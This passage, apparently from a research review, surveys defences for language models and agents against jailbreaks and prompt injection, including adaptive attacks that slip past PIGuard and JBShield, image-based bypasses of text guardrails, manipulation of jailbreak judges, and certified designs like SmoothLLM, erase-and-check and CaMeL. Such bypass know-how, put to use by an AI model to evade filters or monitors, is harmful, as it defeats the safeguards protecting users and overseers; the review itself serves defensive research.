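PIGuard blocked every static attack because it detects text that reads like an instruction. The adaptive attack used text that reads like ordinary data. This worked best when users let the content determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. The attack's success rate against PIGuard was 54.2% for such requests and 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task.

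Ma and colleagues also gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons each attempt had failed. The attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote texts that the agent no longer followed. Access to scores may therefore explain less of the high success rates in the twelve-defence study than critics suppose. However, the attackers in the two studies also differed in other ways, including the number of queries and the models they attacked.

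The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded 1.8% of the time with no defence and 0.8% with PIGuard. Defences that restrict an agent's actions did much better than most detectors, although *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers of such defences have also relied mostly on static benchmarks.

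*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static attacks with six adaptive ones on two small models. The paper reports the highest success rate that any attack achieved against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates across the defences rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points, for an average rise of 15.8 points across the two models.

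This rise probably overstates the effect of adapting the attack. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they describe as a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack, part of the rise comes from the choice of cases. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases.

He and colleagues also proposed a defence, RETA, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. In their own tests, none of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in more than four of the 40 cases (10%). The sample is small, and the history of image defences suggests waiting for an outside re-test.

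### The re-test of JBShield

JBShield tries to detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activations. It computes one score for signs of a harmful topic and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a request only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, including a test with a version of GCG they had adapted to the defence.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found a flaw in that design. Both scores must be high to raise an alarm, so an attacker needs to lower only one. The developers' adapted attack had tried to lower the harmful-topic score while raising the jailbreak score, which gave the attacker no advantage. Derya and Sunar's version of GCG lowers the harmful-topic score and also weakens the internal signal that makes the model refuse.

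On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded against JBShield's detector 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the most successful one. JBShield also has a second component, which changes the model's activations to make it refuse. Against both components together, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. JBShield's original evaluation had included an adaptive attack, but with an unsuitable objective, as had happened with several image defences.

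Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector that looks for unusual patterns across several layers of the model. It separated their own attack from ordinary requests with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second attack, which they designed with full knowledge of the new detector, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Only Derya and Sunar have tested the detector so far, and the extra computation is weak evidence of robustness, as it is for image defences.

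### Stacked safeguards

Developers often respond to the weaknesses of single defences by using several at once. If two safeguards each let through 20% of attacks and fail independently, only 4% get past both. But if they tend to fail on the same attacks, the combined rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each lets through and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, three times as many as under independence.

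Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether safeguards fail independently. They applied seven safeguards to Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, and attacked each one separately with the same 100 harmful requests. For each pair, they measured how closely the lists of successful requests agreed.

Some agreement between safeguards is inevitable because some requests are easier to get answered than others. To measure this effect, the same attack was run several times on the unprotected model, and the lists of answered requests from different runs had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. The measurements were too imprecise to show that the safeguards share a weakness, but they don't support the assumption that the safeguards are independent.

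Most of the stack's protection came from one safeguard, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. It cut the success rate of an evolutionary search attack from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards had no measurable effect. One of these five used the model's activations to detect harmful requests. It distinguished ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the requests that the attack had rewritten.

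The strong result also depended on the attack. The first attack got 3% of requests past the best safeguard, but 19% got through when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to rewrite them, although this attack had a thirtieth of the search budget.

Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, more attacks got through the complete stack of safeguards than the results of attacking each safeguard separately implied. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. These numbers come from small, old models and may not apply to current ones.

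### What a guardrail was allowed to read

When a protected model refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the guardrail or from the model itself. Published safety figures usually count both together. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them by counting how often the guardrail's standard refusal message appeared.

The tests used one text-based guardrail with two models that accept both text and images, and 100 harmful requests per setting. The guardrail and the models stayed the same, but the text that reached the guardrail changed.

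| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The attacker's encoded request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded one | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the first setting by moving the request from text to an image, which the guardrail cannot read and therefore cannot block. On Pixtral 12B, one of the models tested, attacks through images succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, about 60% with either of two text-based guardrails, and 2% with a guardrail that could read images.

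The third setting, in which the guardrail receives the request as it was before the attacker encoded it, cannot occur in a real system, because the encoding would then be pointless. Researchers can create this setting by accident, because benchmark software often stores only the original request and passes it to every part of the defence. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in one defence's published code, in four other test programs and in the benchmark. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time in this setting, compared with 25–48% when the guardrail received the encoded request.

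The mistake also inflated results for ECSO, a defence that checks the model's answer and may generate a new one from a description of the image. Across seven combinations of model and attack, the largest apparent reduction in attack success was 63 percentage points. That reduction fell to 3 points, which could have been due to chance, when ECSO could read only what an attacker would actually send.

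These measurements show which component refused a request, but not how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests itself. To measure a guardrail's benefit, researchers need to run the same attacks with and without it.

### Errors by automatic judges

A defence's measured robustness is too high when the judge labels harmful answers as harmless, and too low when it makes the opposite mistake.

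Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested jailbreak judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. Adding harmless framing around the harmful text, without altering the text itself, changed 57% to 100% of the verdicts from general-purpose chat models. Adding just one sentence of refusal at the start changed 39% to 88% of them. A model that begins with a refusal and then answers anyway could therefore be judged safe.

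A classifier trained for this task changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time. But when Gao attacked it with GCG, using full access to its weights, 21 of 30 harmful answers that it had confidently classified as harmful passed as harmless. A defence can also benefit from a judge's mistakes without any attack on the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence which uses the judge as a filter always gets a perfect score, because it removes every answer the judge would flag.

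The second kind of mistake makes attacks look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers from four models, all flagged as harmful by an automatic judge. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges then rated a balanced selection of these answers. Their average accuracy was between 53% and 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

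The sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged. It left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify, so judges could still be better than chance in general. But borderline answers like those in the sample are common in tests of attacks, and they can change which attack appears strongest.

A judge's false alarms inflate the success rate more when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in the paper, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for such errors and the lowest afterwards. Their correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people consider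 harmful. This can overcorrect when a judge flags several answers to the same request, since only one of them needs to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score during training without defeating the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand, so miscounted successes are unlikely to explain their results. Such errors are less of a problem in prompt-injection tests when a program checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, as in AgentDojo. These checks still failed in some cases during the contest, and human judges had to decide the appeals.

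## Randomised and certified defences for language models and agents, 2023–2026

Some researchers looked for guarantees for language models like those that smoothing had given image classifiers, rather than testing defences against more attacks. They could not reuse the Gaussian theorem directly because it covers small changes to numbers, whereas an attacker can add any words to a prompt. Guarantees for text rest on assumptions about how attack strings behave or where the attacker puts them, and guarantees for agents come from restricting what the system can do.

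### SmoothLLM: random changes and a majority vote

GCG, the gradient attack on text, adds a suffix of mostly meaningless characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing a small share of the suffix's characters often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten. Their defence exploits this fragility in four steps.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
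2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to decide which responses are harmful.
4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the responses that agree with it.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender does not know whether it contains an attack or where.

To calculate how well the vote works, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable": the attack fails if k or more of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack, which is the probability that at least k changes land in the suffix. The vote then stops the attack with probability

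Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

In the Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters replaces 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, it fails about 78% of the time against a single copy and about 99% of the time against a vote over ten copies.

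Unlike the Gaussian theorem, this formula holds only for suffixes that meet the assumption, and a defender cannot check whether an unseen suffix meets it.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Using two copies with random character replacements reduced these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, and using more than six reduced both to below 1%.

SmoothLLM helped less against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, leaving no fragile suffix to disrupt. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. SmoothLLM also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence used 20 copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy.

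Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG cannot compute a gradient through random character changes, so the researchers optimised suffixes against a smooth approximation of the defence and then tested them on the real defence. These suffixes did no better than suffixes built for an undefended model. With image defences, a result like this often meant that the adaptive attack was weak.

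*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also reports that character changes work well against GCG, but describes their protection against PAIR as moderate and their effect on normal performance as unfavourable. It instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Replacing the strict assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after k changes. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly placed changes, they fitted the curve

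success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives about 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. When the changes were in one continuous block, the fitted curve levelled off at about 4.3%.

They therefore allow for a failure rate ε. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more changes land in the suffix. Setting ε to zero recovers the original guarantee. In their example, an organisation wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. They read k = 6 off the curve and recommend ten copies.

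This is more realistic, but ε comes from an average over many attacks, while the formula requires a value that holds for the particular suffix. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, or that 5% of suffixes survive every change and the rest never do. A vote over ten copies stops nearly all attacks in the first case, but in the second, no number of copies stops the suffixes that always survive.

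Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. They tested only 7-billion-parameter models and warn that the fitted curves may not apply to other models or attacks. Their certificate is therefore closer to a forecast from known attacks than to the proofs for image classifiers.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) limited the length of attack strings but made no assumption about how the strings behave. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter, which is any program that labels a text harmful or safe. For attacks at the end of a prompt, it works as follows.

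1. Choose a maximum length d, measured in tokens.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
3. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version. Otherwise label it safe.

Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let the attacker add a suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d. After the procedure removes m tokens, P is left. The filter flags P, so the procedure labels the attacked prompt harmful. This proof holds regardless of what the suffix contains or how the attacker found it.

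For example, suppose each word is one token, d is 5, and the filter flags "write a phishing email". An attacker adds three words that make the filter label the whole text safe.

| Words removed | Text the filter checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | write a phishing email blue seven lamp | Safe |
| 1 | write a phishing email blue seven | Safe |
| 2 | write a phishing email blue | Safe |
| 3 | write a phishing email | Harmful |

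The procedure can also raise false alarms. "Write a phishing email awareness guide for staff" is a reasonable request, but removing its last four words leaves the harmful request "Write a phishing email".

The share of harmful prompts that the method certifiably catches equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful prompts, so measuring it doesn't require running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, the share was 92% of 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it was 100% of 120 requests. A sample of that size is still compatible with a true miss rate of 2% or 3%, and the requests came from the same collection as DistilBERT's training examples, so the filter may do worse on other kinds of harmful request.

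The guarantee greatly improves detection of attacks within its limits. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter alone, 20-token suffixes reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. Erase-and-check with the same filter and d = 20 is guaranteed to detect all of those prompts. In the suffix setting, erase-and-check also labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly with either filter.

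The number of checks grows quickly as the procedure covers more kinds of attack. A suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure must check every combination of removals, and a 30-token prompt has 768,212 ways to remove at most six tokens. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues also propose faster versions that check only some of the shortened texts. One caught over 90% of GCG attacks while checking 30% of the shortened texts, but these versions have no guarantee, and the attacks in the test targeted the filter rather than the faster versions.

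The proof does not cover an attacker who rewords the harmful request, because none of the shortened texts then matches the original and the filter's accuracy on the original no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes for future work. Rewording is a basic case for language models, so this limit is more serious than the limit on suffix length.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

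For agents, a guarantee can also come from restricting what the model does, which does not require judging whether a text is malicious. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text.

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but cannot use tools. A separate interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

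Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to Julie. The program reads the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends Julie the summary. If the notes contain a planted instruction to email a stranger, the privileged model never reads it, so it cannot add that step to the program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Only trusted information can determine the program that sets which tools the agent uses and in what order. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot create a new one. For example, the user may ask for one action if an invoice is overdue and another if it is not, and the data in the invoice then determines which action the agent takes.

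A fixed plan does not protect the values it uses. If the program takes an address from a document, an attacker who controls the document could change where a message goes. CaMeL therefore attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the capability lists where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these capabilities against security policies and allows or blocks the call. This check depends on someone having written suitable policies.

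CaMeL's designers also exclude from the guarantee attacks that affect only text, such as a planted passage that makes a summary misleading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists two further limits. Side channels can leak information, as CaMeL's designers demonstrated. The system also mislabels untrusted text that a user pastes into a request, because it treats everything the user writes as trusted.

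### The cost in completed tasks

In the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Later tests showed a larger drop in performance. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

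How much a defence reduces task performance depends on whether the agent can plan the task in advance. By the count in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Li, Wen and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require this, such as following a legitimate instruction on a web page, and combined them with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

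| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model derives from the user's request. DRIFT makes a plan in advance but uses another model to judge whether the agent may depart from it.

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program. Setup may also have contributed, since Ma and colleagues note that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format. The zero attack success rate has little practical value because an agent that does nothing would achieve the same rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that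 their benchmark is small and that its attacks are weak against the newest models.

ROPE, by Ma and several of the same colleagues, works without a fixed plan. It blocks a sensitive action if an important detail, such as the recipient of a payment, comes from untrusted content instead of the user. On the AgentDyn tasks, GPT-4o mini completed 43.3% with ROPE and 46.7% without it, a difference of two tasks out of 60. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. ROPE's designers ran these tests themselves, so it still needs an outside evaluation.

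### An adaptive test of Progent

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also tested Progent with an attack designed for it. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with limited ability to use tools. The test covered eight user tasks in each of three groups, with three runs of each.

| Condition | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
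| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack, but it left many tasks unfinished and required about 15 times as many calls to the language model. The adaptive result is harder to interpret. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests that it was poor. The paper suggests that trying to make the planted instruction look harmless to Progent also made the agent less likely to follow it. In one of the three groups, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The paper calls its results preliminary and does not claim that Progent would withstand a stronger attack.

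### When several agents work together

A guarantee for one agent does not automatically extend to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a main agent gives tasks to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. Text that one agent handles as untrusted data can become part of the instructions to another agent, which then treats it as trusted. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, every such system with two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data.

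Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any program that puts a tool's output into another agent's instructions, which restores the guarantee for the whole system. The evaluation used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
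| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The proof shows that running CaMeL in each agent does not secure the system, even though attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time on average. The benchmark used only fixed attacks, and none of them succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

On 112 tasks from another benchmark, protecting each agent with CaMeL still lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. More capable models may be better at writing a complete program in advance, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

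### Narrow guarantees and broad claims

On the AgentDyn tasks, MetaSecAlign looks much more useful than CaMeL. It completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded only 9% of the time. But its protection comes from training, and the search attack in the twelve-defence study nearly always got past it. CaMeL's guarantee is narrower, covering only that text returned by a tool cannot add a step to the agent's program. An attacker cannot defeat that guarantee by rewording the text, because the model that writes the program never reads it. As with certificates for image classifiers, the guarantee covers the design, and an error in the interpreter's code could still break it.

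*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports the two kinds of protection separately for a single system. Code outside the model uses only trusted inputs to decide which operation to run and whether to allow any action. Because there are only a few levels of trust, Shkolnikov could check their combinations and prove that untrusted text cannot change these decisions if the code works correctly and each input has the right label.

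The system also has the model reduce untrusted text to plain facts before using it, which is meant to protect the content of its answers. No proof covers this step. In tests on one model, Gemma 4 26B, it raised the share of planted instructions that the system resisted from 27% to 94%, and the figure was 87% under adaptive attacks. A better attack could lower that figure. The attacker could change what the user reads, but the proof that they cannot trigger an unauthorised action would still hold.
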